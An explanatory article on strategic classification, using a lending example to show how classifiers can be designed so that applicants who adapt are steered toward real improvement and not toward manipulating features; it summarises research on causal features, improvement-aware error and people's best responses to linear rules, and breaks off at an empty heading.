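# Designing classifiers that penalise error and reward genuine improvement when people adapt

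## Why a classifier must anticipate how people respond to it

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups according to their recorded features. Banks use classifiers to choose borrowers, and employers use them to choose staff. Designers usually train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes and assume that future cases will follow the same pattern. That assumption can fail when the cases are people who want a particular decision, because they can change the features that decide it. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem.

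Suppose a lender scores applicants on their savings and the quality of their online profiles. In its past records, both correlate with repayment. Savings help directly, since a borrower with a cushion can keep paying after losing a job. A well-kept profile doesn't help anyone repay, but people in steady work tend to have one, so it still helps predict repayment. Once applicants learn that both features count, some will save more and others will rewrite their profiles. The savers become safer borrowers while the others remain as risky as before, but the lender sees higher scores from both groups.

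Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how much such responses harm a model's predictions in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app modelled on digital credit, in which lenders use data about phone use to decide who gets a loan. The app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what a model inferred. One message offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the model classified them as high earners. Sending more texts does not raise anyone's income, so a participant who did it for the reward was only misleading the model. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to change lost about 8%. Among real borrowers, it is harder to tell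 whether a change in behaviour is misleading. The paper cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. Some of that saving may be for show and some may be real thrift, but a lender cannot distinguish them from the account balance.

Keeping a classifier's rule secret may not stop people from adapting to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, doubted that secrecy would hold, because rules leak, outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, and regulation in some fields requires disclosure. People also respond to what they guess the rule is. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical,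 because they believe that an AI values this. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their analytical approach at 6.00 out of 7 on average, against 5.59 for those who expected a human, although nobody had told them what the AI rewarded. The shift is modest and most of the evidence consists of self-descriptions, but it suggests that a lender cannot rely on a secret formula to keep applicants from changing their behaviour.

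### The two-stage game

Hardt and his co-authors modelled the situation as a game with two moves. The designer first publishes a classifier. Each agent, a person the classifier will judge, then decides whether to change any features before the decision. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The order matters because the designer has to commit to a rule before seeing how anyone responds.

An agent's features form a list x, and the true outcome y is +1 if the agent would repay the loan and −1 if not. A linear classifier has a list of weights w, one per feature, and computes the score w·x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. One entry of x is a constant, whose weight sets the threshold. The decision f(x) is +1 (acceptance) if the score is positive or, by convention, zero, and −1 (rejection) if it is negative.

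Changing features from x to x′ costs the agent an amount c(x, x′), in money or time or trouble. The agent's best response, Δ(x), is the set of features that leaves the most benefit after subtracting this cost:

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. An agent whom the rule already accepts therefore does not move, and an agent whom it rejects moves only if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The 2 only sets the scale for costs, so a cost of 1 is half of what acceptance is worth to the agent.

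The standard model assumes that agents know the rule exactly and that the designer knows their costs. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) says that assuming full knowledge of the rule is useful for the worst case but far from true in practice.

To determine whether a change of features benefits the lender, the model also needs a qualification function, η(x), which gives the probability that an agent who comes to have features x has the true outcome +1. A change from x to x′ is an improvement if η(x′) is higher than η(x). It is manipulation, or gaming, if it makes the decision more favourable without changing η. The definition says "comes to have" because η must capture the effect of changing features. People with good profiles repay more often in the lender's records, but η must not rise when somebody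 merely polishes a profile. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, pointed out that positing a qualification function means making a strong causal claim, namely that the features determine the outcome. The designer has to work without knowing η.

### Three ways to count mistakes

Suppose an applicant has $6,000 saved and a profile the lender rates at 2 points. She will repay if she has at least $8,000 saved and default otherwise, whatever her profile. Each extra $1,000 in savings costs her 0.8, in the units above, and each extra profile point costs 0.3.

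Under a profile-heavy rule, the score is savings + profile − 10, which gives her −2. She can close the gap by adding two profile points for 0.6 or two thousand in savings for 1.6. She polishes her profile, gets the loan and defaults.

Under a savings-heavy rule, the score is savings + 0.2 × profile − 8.4, which also gives her −2. Closing the gap through the profile would now take ten points and cost 3, more than acceptance is worth to her. Saving two thousand still costs 1.6, so she saves, gets the loan and repays. Her shortfall was the same under both rules, and she responded differently only because the weights changed.

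Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, set out three error rates that treat these cases differently:

- Ordinary error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. It applies the rule to the features people had before they adapted and compares the decision with the labels they had then.
- Strategic error is the probability that f(Δ(x)) ≠ y. It applies the rule to the adapted features but keeps the old labels.
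- Improvement-aware error is the probability that f(Δ(x)) ≠ y′, where y′ is the label after adaptation, equal to +1 with probability η(Δ(x)).

For the applicant above they come out as follows. The last row adds a stricter version of the savings-heavy rule.

| Rule | What the applicant does | Ordinary error | Strategic error | Improvement-aware error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile-heavy | Polishes her profile, gets the loan, defaults | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
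| Savings-heavy | Saves, gets the loan, repays | Correct | Mistake | Correct |
| Savings-heavy, threshold raised by 2.5 | Changes nothing, gets no loan | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Under the savings-heavy rule the lender makes a good loan, but strategic error counts it as a mistake because it compares the acceptance with the applicant's label from when she had 6 thousand saved. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, objected to strategic error for this reason. Because labels do change, a designer who minimises it gets a less accurate classifier than was possible, and also misses the chance to help people become qualified.

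A designer who simply minimises strategic error ends up with the stricter rule. The applicant will accept a cost of at most 2 to get a loan, and each point of score costs her at least 0.8, so she will close a gap of at most 2.5 points. If everyone has these costs, raising the threshold by 2.5 ensures that only people who would have passed the old rule without adapting can reach the new one. The applicant now faces a gap of 4.5 and gives up. Someone with the same profile but 9 thousand saved, who was a good borrower all along, has to save another 1.5 thousand to get a loan. Miller and his co-authors write that classifiers built to resist all adaptation are liable to be too conservative and to burden the people they judge.

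The bottom row of the table also shows a gap in improvement-aware error. The lender rejected someone who would have become a good borrower under a milder rule, but the decision counts as correct under all three measures because she stayed unqualified. Improvement-aware error stops penalising the designer for improvement, but it does not give the designer a reason to encourage it. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) likewise treats predicting well after people adapt and getting people to adapt for the better as different aims, and the best rule for one need not be the best for the other. A designer who wants both has to include both aims in the objective.

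### Why past data cannot supply the answer

Strategic error is especially practical because a designer who knows the costs of adapting can estimate it from old records. For each past applicant and each candidate rule, the designer works out the applicant's best response, applies the rule to that response and compares the decision with the recorded outcome.

The outcome on file is the wrong one for calculating improvement-aware error, because it shows what the applicant did with 6 thousand saved, not what she would have done with 8 thousand. No dataset of past loans contains that second outcome. Miller and colleagues call the label after adaptation a counterfactual, meaning the outcome a person would have had with different features, given the features she started from.

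The lender could instead look up other people who had 8 thousand saved all along. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that whether these people are a fair guide depends on the kind of feature. If the features people change cause the outcome and are independent of its unrecorded causes, adaptation alters how many people have each set of features, but people with a given set still turn out as they did before, so the old records remain a reliable guide. If the features merely correlate with the outcome, as the profile does, the old records are misleading. After the rule becomes public, the people with good profiles include steady earners who always had one and newcomers who have just written one, so a smaller share of them repay than in the records. More data on adapted profiles would not help the lender tell the two groups apart. A lender's feature list will usually include both kinds of feature.

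Even when all the features are causal, agents stop changing once they reach the acceptance threshold, because going further takes more effort and brings no benefit. They therefore cluster around whatever threshold the rule sets, possibly where the old records hold few cases. Errors there can be serious. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) explains that if a published rule wrongly accepts some set of features, a growing number of agents may adopt those features to exploit the error.

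So the features after adaptation depend on the rule, and the labels depend on it through the features. Shrivastava and colleagues note that nobody can observe these labels before deployment. The lender could deploy a rule and wait for the loans to be repaid or default, but that would yield labels for only one rule, and the designer needs to compare many. The new records would also show borrowers only after they had adapted, so the lender would not learn who had started with 6 thousand and who had always had 8 thousand.

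### From preventing gaming to encouraging effort

The distinction between changes that affect the outcome and changes that do not predates the two-stage game; Miller and colleagues find it in 1997 work on statistical risk assessment in lending. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless set it aside and treated every response as gaming. This looks reasonable in their opening example, where the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If an admissions office used that number, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In their game, the designer's payoff is the probability of matching each agent's original label, which is one minus the strategic error. That choice made the problem tractable when the cost of a change is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones, and they found efficient algorithms for this case that come arbitrarily close to the best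 possible accuracy. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. On data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The assumption suits spam well because a message edited to get past the filter is still spam.

Treating all effort as gaming fits borrowers and students less well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, first circulated in 2018, argued that this leaves out the effort that goes into self-improvement. A student can raise a test score by learning the material or by memorising tricks for that test, and the way a teacher weights tests against homework affects which is the better strategy. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when a rule that depends only on observed features can make the useful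 kind of effort the agent's best choice. A rule that used only features nobody can change would prevent gaming, but it would also give people no reason to improve.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* summarises results showing that learning a classifier for people who improve in response to it is sometimes easier than ordinary learning, where nobody responds, and sometimes harder than learning when people only game the classifier.

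The lender's design problem is roughly to choose weights w so that, after applicants have best-responded, most of the people it accepts repay and most of those it rejects would not have. The weights should also make saving worthwhile for an applicant with 6 thousand in the bank, even though rewriting her profile would cost her much less. To choose them, the lender has past records of features and outcomes and some idea of what each change costs applicants, but no access to η.

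## Deciding which feature changes count as improvement

The lender must first sort its features into three groups. Improvable features, such as savings, affect whether someone repays. Manipulable features, such as the quality of an online profile, can change the score but do not affect repayment. Immutable features, such as age, can help predict repayment, but the applicant cannot change them.

The right group for a feature depends partly on how people change it. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues point out in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) that faking a feature never improves the outcome, even if the feature normally affects it. An applicant can raise a savings balance by spending less or by borrowing from a relative for a week. A lender that sees only one day's balance may need a better measure, such as the average over a year, before it can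 treat savings as improvable.

### Why correlation cannot sort the features

Suppose savings and profile ratings matched exactly in the lender's records, so that everyone with $6,000 saved had a profile rated 6, and only savings affected how much a person could repay. A rule that puts all its weight on savings would then give the same scores as a rule that puts half on each feature, and the lender could not tell them apart by collecting more records of the same kind. Bechavod and colleagues use a case of this form to show what happens once people adapt. Only the rule with all its weight on savings remains accurate. If the weight is split evenly and an applicant adds two profile points, her predicted ability to repay rises by 1, but her actual ability does not change.

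Two features in real data seldom match exactly, so a regression can usually estimate a separate weight for each. Those weights can still mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both a feature and the outcome. For example, applicants from wealthy families might have better profiles and also relatives who cover a missed payment. The regression would then attribute the effect of the relatives' help to the profile.

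Correlation also doesn't show which way an effect runs. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. Contributions and skill would be correlated either way, but rewarding contributions would produce better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

### Improvement as an effect of the rule

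Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average effect on the true label of exposing people to the classifier:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

The first term is the average of the counterfactual labels described earlier. The definition treats the published rule like a medical treatment, and I(f) is its average effect on the people who received it. Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. The gaming category therefore includes rules that leave people worse off as well as rules that change nothing. Because I(f) is an average, it can also be positive for a rule that makes some people less likely to repay.

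It would be natural to assume that a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can produce nothing but gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables. In a lending version, X is the amount of steady work an applicant does, Y is her ability to repay (here a number, not just +1 or −1) and Z is the quality of her profile. They are related as follows, where each U is independent random variation:

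X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = Y + U₃

The lender scores people on Z alone, and each extra point of score is worth 1 to the applicant. Changing X and Z by a = (a₁, a₂) costs her (1/2)aᵀCa, where C is a two-by-two matrix. Its off-diagonal entries determine whether changing one feature lowers or raises the cost of changing the other.

She chooses a to maximise a₂ − (1/2)aᵀCa, so Ca = (0, 1). For C = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], this means 2a₁ − a₂ = 0 and −a₁ + a₂ = 1, so a = (1, 2). The extra unit of work raises her ability to repay by 1. The lender never looks at work, but she does it because it makes her profile easier to improve. The term (1/2)aᵀCa is 2 if she adds two profile points alone, and 1 if she also adds a unit of work. This could happen if a job gives her something to write about.

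If the off-diagonal entries are +1 instead, the solution is a = (−1, 2). She still adds two profile points, but she now works less and her ability to repay falls by 1, as it might if polishing a profile took time away from paid work. The causal relations among X, Y and Z are the same in both versions. So the lender needs to know not only which features affect repayment, but also how difficult each change is and how making one change affects the difficulty of another.

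### What an improving rule reveals about causes

Miller and colleagues went on to prove that anyone who can reliably find improving rules must be able to solve a causal problem too. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Suppose a designer has the graph with its arrowheads missing, so that it shows which variables have a direct link but not which one affects the other. Suppose the designer also has a procedure that takes data, a choice of label and a cost function, and returns a rule with I(f) above zero or reports that none exists. To find the direction of a link between A and B, the designer would proceed as follows:

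1. Treat B as the label and the other variables as features, and add an exact copy of A to the features.
2. Make it free to change A, and make changing anything else cost more than any decision could be worth. Agents will then change only A.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that raises B on average.

If B affects A, changing A cannot affect B, even indirectly, because that would create a loop in the graph, so the procedure must report failure. If A affects B, some change to A raises B, and a rule can reward people for making that change. The right change may depend on A's original value, which is why the rule needs the copy. Since changing A is free, everyone complies and B rises on average. An improving rule therefore exists, and the procedure must return one. Its answer gives the direction of the arrow, so one request per link is enough to find the direction of every arrow in the graph.

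The proof assumes that the graph has no loops, that the variables have no hidden common causes and stay within fixed bounds, and that agents at least roughly best-respond. It also assumes that whenever A affects B, some change to A raises B's average. This last condition fails, for example, if Y = εX, where ε is random with an average of zero and independent of X, because a larger X then spreads Y out without raising its average. X is a cause of Y, but no rule could use it to produce improvement.

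Miller and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a computational barrier to causal modelling. The results reflect the known limit that passive observation generally cannot determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point, though someone who can intervene may be able to. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for every label and every set of costs. A lender has an easier problem, because it needs to know only what affects repayment, not how all its features affect one another.

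Some earlier researchers assumed a cost function that is positive only for changes that improve a person's true outcome, and higher for larger improvements. This assumption does not avoid the problem either. Miller and colleagues proved that a designer who could construct such a function from data could use it to orient the graph in much the same way.

### Experimenting with the rule

A lender can intervene by changing its rule, then watch what happens. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, used such interventions to get around the obstacle that Miller and colleagues had found. In their model the outcome is a number, y = w*·x plus noise, where w* lists the true effect of each feature. The designer sees only some of the features. Agents choose actions that may change several features at once, and the effort an action takes grows with the square of its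 size. Shavit and colleagues considered three goals: raising outcomes, predicting outcomes after people adapt, and recovering the true effects w*.

Raising outcomes requires the least knowledge. With squared costs, the average gain in outcomes is linear in the weights, so the designer can measure each feature's gain separately and add them up. For d visible features, the designer tries d + 1 rules, one that rewards nothing, as a baseline, and one for each feature that rewards only that feature. The best rule of a given overall size then weights each feature in proportion to its gain over the baseline. If rewarding savings raised average repayment by 3 units, rewarding a budgeting course raised it by 4 and rewarding profiles had no effect, the weights would be in the ratio 3 : 4 : 0. The lender would not have to know which actions people took or which hidden features changed, and it could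 test all the rules at once on different groups of applicants.

Accurate prediction is harder because the error after adaptation can have several local minima. That error is the sum of the error on people's original features and the error in predicting how adaptation changes their outcomes. Shavit and colleagues' method is guaranteed to work only if a rule fitted to unadapted data overestimates how much adaptation improves outcomes. To recover w*, the designer must see every causal feature, and people must be able to move the features in every direction. Under those conditions, the designer looks for the rule that would prompt the most informative responses, publishes it and runs an ordinary regression on the adapted data.

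The goals can conflict when a cause is hidden. Shavit and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how defensively people drive.

| Feature the insurer rewards | What follows | Goal it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning a car | People buy new cars and drive more carefully to protect them, though ownership itself does not reduce accidents | Better outcomes |
| Driving a minivan | Minivan drivers tend to be careful parents, but someone who buys one for the discount drives no better | Accurate prediction |
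| Holding a motorcycle licence | The training itself makes people safer, but learning to ride makes them more reckless and the net effect is harmful | Recovered effects |

If the insurer could see every causal feature, the true weights w* would also predict best. The rule that raises outcomes most could still differ from w*, because the paper's formula for that rule gives extra weight to features that people can change easily.

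Decisions are less accurate while the designer is experimenting, and each round has to last until the outcomes are known. Shavit and colleagues recommend the approach for outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and they assume that each round involves new people.

### Using past changes of rule

A lender that has already changed its rule several times may be able to learn from the changes without a dedicated experiment. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, treat the published rule as an instrumental variable. Economists use this term for something that shifts a suspected cause without being tied to the hidden factors that confuse the comparison. The rule has to meet three conditions:

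- It influences the features people present.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It is independent of people's unobserved backgrounds.

The method needs data on the rule each person faced, her adapted features and her true outcome. One regression estimates how features respond to the weights in the rule, and a second estimates how outcomes respond to them. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the effect of the features on the outcome. If one more unit of weight on savings leads people to save another $2,000 on average and raises repayment by 1 unit, each extra $1,000 raises repayment by 0.5 units. If one more unit of weight on profiles raises profile ratings by 5 points and leaves repayment unchanged, the effect of profiles is zero. When one weight moves several features, multiplication by an inverse matrix replaces the division.

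Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants modelled on admissions data for 1,000 students. They set the effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero, gave disadvantaged applicants lower scores and grades, and made it harder for them to improve. An ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 more SAT points raise college grade average by about 0.05 points. The instrumental method converged on the true effect of zero over 5,000 rounds. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of people and grows as the designer varies the rule less. A lender that halves the variance of its weights to treat applicants more alike needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

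The second condition fails if the rule changes something unrecorded that also affects the outcome. This happens with the car insurer above, because rewarding ownership makes people drive more carefully. Harris and colleagues think their model suits university admissions better, because a student's social background is hard to change. The third condition fails if the lender tightened its rule because weaker applicants were arriving. Harris and colleagues also assume linear effects, squared effort costs and agents who know the rule exactly. They advise checking the assumptions about behaviour in each setting before trusting the estimates.

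### Repeated regression on adapted data

Bechavod and colleagues found that under some conditions a designer can learn each feature's true effect on the outcome just by periodically refitting an ordinary regression. In their model, each agent has limited effort and puts all of it into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. If the current rule puts a large weight on a feature, people work to raise it. If the feature affects the outcome, their outcomes improve too, which supports the large weight. If it doesn't, the feature rises while outcomes stay flat, so the correlation weakens and the next regression reduces the weight.

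This works only for features that people have changed. In one example, the true effects of two features are 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and both are equally hard to change. The first rule happens to put more weight on the weaker feature, so everyone raises that one. The regression correctly estimates its effect as 1, but the data contain nothing about the other feature. When many sets of weights fit equally well, statistical software commonly chooses the smallest, which here gives the stronger feature a weight of zero. Nobody then tries to raise it, and the designer never finds out that its effect is twice as large. Bechavod and colleagues fix this by having the designer, in effect, experiment again. The designer deliberately puts a large weight on directions that the data have not yet covered, so that after at most d rounds people have tried all d features.

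Their result also holds only if no hidden factor affects both features and outcomes, a problem Harris and colleagues set out to solve. The regression cannot separate the effects of features that people always change together. If applicants fake their savings, it will show no effect of savings on outcomes.

All of these methods assume that the designer eventually sees the true outcome for everyone it scores. But a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. To use these methods unchanged, it would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

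### How the sorting determines what data to collect

After sorting its features, the lender still has to decide which records to trust. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that adaptation shifts the data in two ways, each of which requires different data.

When features only correlate with the outcome, the old repayment rates no longer hold once people adapt, but the lender can correct them. Suppose a rule requires a profile rating of 8. In the old records, 90% of people rated 8 repaid, and 50% of those rated 6 did. If 100 people already have an 8 and another 100 raise their rating from 6 to 8 without becoming more likely to repay, the repayment rate among people rated 8 falls to 70%. The lender can calculate this before publishing the rule, using only records of people who had not adapted, if it can predict who will raise their rating.

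With causal features, the old repayment rate at each level of savings can still hold when more people reach the higher levels. Statisticians call this a covariate shift. The lender then needs reliable estimates at the levels people will move to. To get them, it may have to collect outcomes after people adapt. The old rates fail if savings are linked to an unrecorded cause of repayment. For example, if people with helpful relatives both save more and repay more often, someone who newly reaches $8,000 without such relatives will be a worse risk than the records suggest.

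Horowitz and Rosenfeld's training method takes the sorted list of features as an input, but its accuracy fell only gradually as they sorted more features wrongly.

### Features that stay reliable

A cautious lender might use only causal features. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that this can eliminate error under certain conditions. Suppose that everyone with at least $8,000 saved repays, everyone with less than $6,000 defaults, and hidden circumstances decide the cases in between. The lender ignores profiles and requires $8,000 in savings. With the costs used earlier, where each extra $1,000 costs 0.8 and acceptance is worth 2, people will save up to another $2,500. Everyone in the uncertain band can therefore reach $8,000, get a loan and repay it. Those who stay below the threshold would have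 defaulted.

But if the uncertain band started at 4 thousand, people with less than 5.5 thousand would not find reaching the threshold worthwhile, and the lender would turn away some who would have repaid. The result also fails if no amount of savings guarantees repayment. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data.

Using only causes can also waste information. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, look for a larger set of features that is still safe. They call a set invariant if the probability of the outcome given those features stays the same whatever agents do. The direct causes of the outcome form one invariant set. A larger one, the stable blanket, adds consequences of the outcome that agents can neither change nor influence, and the other direct causes of those consequences. A lender might include a record of past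 financial trouble, if it reflects a person's ability to repay and nobody can rewrite it.

Kühne and colleagues proved that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the causes alone if agents maximise the predicted value minus their costs, or if they try to make the designer's predictions as wrong as possible. If agents have other aims, the causes alone can predict better. The proof fits insurance premiums, where every change in the prediction matters to the customer, better than yes-or-no loan decisions, where only crossing the threshold matters. It is also about accuracy, so it does not guarantee that anyone will improve.

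If the causal graph is unknown, Kühne and colleagues suggest comparing data from several environments, such as branches or periods with different conditions. The designer tests which sets of features have the same relationship to the outcome in every environment and picks the most predictive of those sets. This can go wrong if people later adapt in a way that is unlike anything in those environments.

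One test of the approach used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors along its length. The task was to predict an outcome based on one sensor while a simulated opponent interfered with two others. According to a graph drawn from the device's partial documentation, only the colour settings were safe to use. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, possibly because background light affected all the sensors. The data-driven method, which used three training environments and no graph, added two sensors that the opponent could not interfere with. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, unless the opponent's options were very limited. A lender should be wary of drawing a causal graph for its applicants from intuition, since such a graph can be wrong even for a partly documented machine.

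### When agents are unsure what affects what

Applicants may not know the causal graph either. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study agents who know which features affect which others but are unsure how strong the effects are or what weights the classifier uses. The paper also distinguishes causal features from desirable ones. For instance, diet and cholesterol both affect the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer that patients change their diet before taking cholesterol-lowering drugs.

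An agent who knows everything compares features by their total contribution to the score, including effects that pass through other features. Under uncertainty, she also avoids features whose contribution is hard to predict. In a simple case with squared costs and independent uncertainties, Efthymiou and colleagues show that the effort she puts into a feature is proportional to

expected contribution ÷ (k₁ + k₂ × variance of the contribution)

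where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. If people are very unsure whether saving helps, they may choose a less useful change whose effect on the score is clearer.

Efthymiou and colleagues simulated this with eight health features, using a causal graph from a survey of medical experts. Each classifier scored agents on a single medical condition, such as high blood pressure, and not on diet, exercise, smoking or alcohol. Agents still put considerable effort into these habits, because each habit affects several conditions. As in the example of steady work and online profiles, a rule can encourage changes it does not measure. Agents put a smaller share of their effort into habits when they were less certain of the classifier's weights. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the simulation used how strongly the experts agreed that a link was causal as the strength of the link itself.

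## Predicting how people will change their features

Once the lender has sorted its features, it can work out how applicants would respond to any rule it might publish. For each applicant who falls short, it needs to predict whether she will try to qualify and which features she will change. The lender needs both predictions to estimate whom the rule will accept and how many of them will repay.

### The best response to a linear rule

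Chen and colleagues measure the cost of a change as a weighted distance. If an agent changes her features by a, a list with one entry for each feature she can change, she pays

c = √(aᵀS⁻¹a)

The matrix S records how easy each feature is to change. If S is diagonal, the cost is √(a₁²/S₁ + a₂²/S₂ + …), so a larger entry makes a feature easier to change. Suppose S is 1 for savings, in thousands of dollars, and 5 for profile points. Adding $1,000 and changing nothing else then costs 1, and adding one profile point costs 1/√5, or about 0.45. These costs replace the fixed costs per unit in the earlier examples. Chen and colleagues used the same values in their experiments, based on an assumption that manipulation is easier than improvement rather than on measurements.

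Now take an applicant whose score w·x is negative, and call her gap g = −w·x. Her best response follows in three steps:

1. As before, she will pay at most 2 for acceptance.
2. If she moves, she stops exactly at the threshold, because a smaller change in the same direction would always be cheaper than going past it. Her change therefore satisfies w·a = g.
3. She picks the cheapest change that closes the gap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·a)² is at most (wᵀSw)(aᵀS⁻¹a). Writing Ω for wᵀSw, this means that closing the gap costs at least g/√Ω. She achieves that minimum only by moving in the direction Sw, so a = (g/Ω)Sw.

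In Ω and Sw, w includes only the features she can change. Her age may affect the size of her gap, but she can't close the gap by changing her age.

She moves if g/√Ω is at most 2, so the largest gap she will close, called the strategic shift, is 2√Ω. After everyone has adapted, the rule accepts exactly the people whose original score was at least −2√Ω, and the lender can find them in its records without simulating each applicant.

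To find the shift for people who only improve, or only manipulate, the lender includes only the features those people change in Ω. For a rule with weights of 0.8 on savings and 0.6 on the profile, savings contribute 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 to Ω and the profile contributes 0.6² × 5 = 1.80, so Ω is 2.44 and the shift is 3.12. The table compares this rule with one that relies more on savings.

| | Weights (0.8, 0.6) | Weights (0.95, 0.3) |
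| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gap she will close by saving alone | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| Largest gap she will close through the profile alone | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Largest gap she will close using both | 3.12 | 2.33 |
| Extra savings if her score is −1.5 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Extra profile points if her score is −1.5 | 1.84 | 1.66 |
| Cost to her if her score is −1.5 | 0.96 | 1.29 |

An applicant 1.5 below the threshold saves about $490 under the first rule and $1,050 under the second. Saving closes 26% of her gap under the first rule and 67% under the second, the same as savings' share of Ω under each rule. The second rule makes acceptance harder for her to reach, and it leads some people to give up, such as someone 2.5 below the threshold who would adapt under the first rule.

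### Why any weight on the profile invites manipulation

The second rule gives the profile less than a third of the weight it gives savings, yet the applicant still adds 1.66 points to the profile. Chen and colleagues proved that if a rule gives any weight to a manipulable feature, everyone who adapts will manipulate to some extent.

This happens because a small change to a second feature adds almost nothing to her total cost when she is already changing the first. Suppose she already plans to save another $1,000, at a cost of 1. Adding a tenth of a profile point raises her cost only to √(1 + 0.01/5), or about 1.001, and raises her score by 0.03. Getting the same 0.03 from extra saving would add about 30 times as much to her cost.

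Manipulation also lets some people gain acceptance when improvement alone would cost them more than acceptance is worth. Under the second rule, an applicant with a score of −2 would face a cost of 2.11 if she closed the gap only by saving, so she would not try. Combining saving with polishing lowers the cost to 1.72, and she goes ahead.

The lender could prevent this by dropping the profile from the rule, but its predictions would be less accurate. On census data about income, Chen and colleagues found that dropping the manipulable features raised a classifier's error, measured before people adapted, from 23% to 34%.

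### Costs that interact and changes that go one way

The off-diagonal entries of S⁻¹ show how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. Suppose a rule gives savings and a budgeting course a weight of 0.6 each, and a unit of either costs 1 on its own. If the costs are independent, the strategic shift is 1.70. If the course makes saving easier, with an off-diagonal entry of −0.5, the shift rises to 2.40. If the course uses up money the person could have saved, with an entry of +0.5, the shift falls to 1.39. A lender that ignored the interaction would misjudge how many people would reach its threshold.

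When features compete, people may even reduce one that the rule rewards. With weights of 0.2 on savings and 0.8 on the course, and an entry of +0.5, the formula predicts that she will cut her savings to do more of the course.

Chen and colleagues allow such interactions among improvable features and among manipulable ones, but not between the two groups. This excludes the earlier example in which steady work made a profile easier to improve. The formula for the full response still works in that example, but Ω no longer splits into one part for improvement and one for manipulation.

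The formula also treats increases and decreases alike, although some features can change in only one direction. A person can gain a doctorate, for example, but not lose one. Building this restriction into the agent's choice would rule out a simple formula, so Chen and colleagues add it to the designer's training objective instead. For each forbidden change that the formula predicts, they add a penalty equal to the size of the change times a constant η. Training then favours weights that do not reward such changes.

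They illustrate this with one person from a dataset on credit card payments. Without the penalty, her predicted route to acceptance included lowering her education level from 3 to 2. With η set to 100, she was instead predicted to clear her one month of overdue payments. The penalty does not rule out forbidden changes, so the designer should still check the predicted responses for them.

### When people change only the cheapest feature

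Shrivastava and colleagues instead assume that raising feature j by one unit costs αⱼ, however much the agent has already changed, and that lowering a feature is free. When the classifier's weights are non-negative, nobody gains by lowering a feature, so the model needs no penalty for lowering features that can only go up.

As in Bechavod and colleagues' model, an agent puts all her effort into the feature that raises her score most per unit of cost, which here is the one with the highest wⱼ/αⱼ. The strategic shift is the value of acceptance times that ratio.

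If each extra $1,000 of savings takes 0.8 units of effort and each profile point takes 0.3, as in the first section, the two rules lead an applicant to change different features. Under weights (0.8, 0.6), a unit of effort raises her score by 1 point through savings or 2 through the profile, so if she is 1.5 below the threshold, she adds 2.5 profile points and saves nothing more. Under weights (0.95, 0.3), a unit of effort raises her score by 1.19 through savings or 1 through the profile, so she saves another $1,580 and leaves her profile unchanged.

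The lender can therefore keep the profile in the rule without causing any manipulation, as long as its weight is less than three eighths of the weight on savings. Under the weighted distance, any positive weight causes some manipulation. Before relying on either result, the lender should find out whether applicants tend to change several features a little or one feature a lot. Applicants have reason to spread their effort across features if each further change to a feature gets harder, as when the first few hours of work on a profile achieve more than the next few.

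### Classifiers that are not linear

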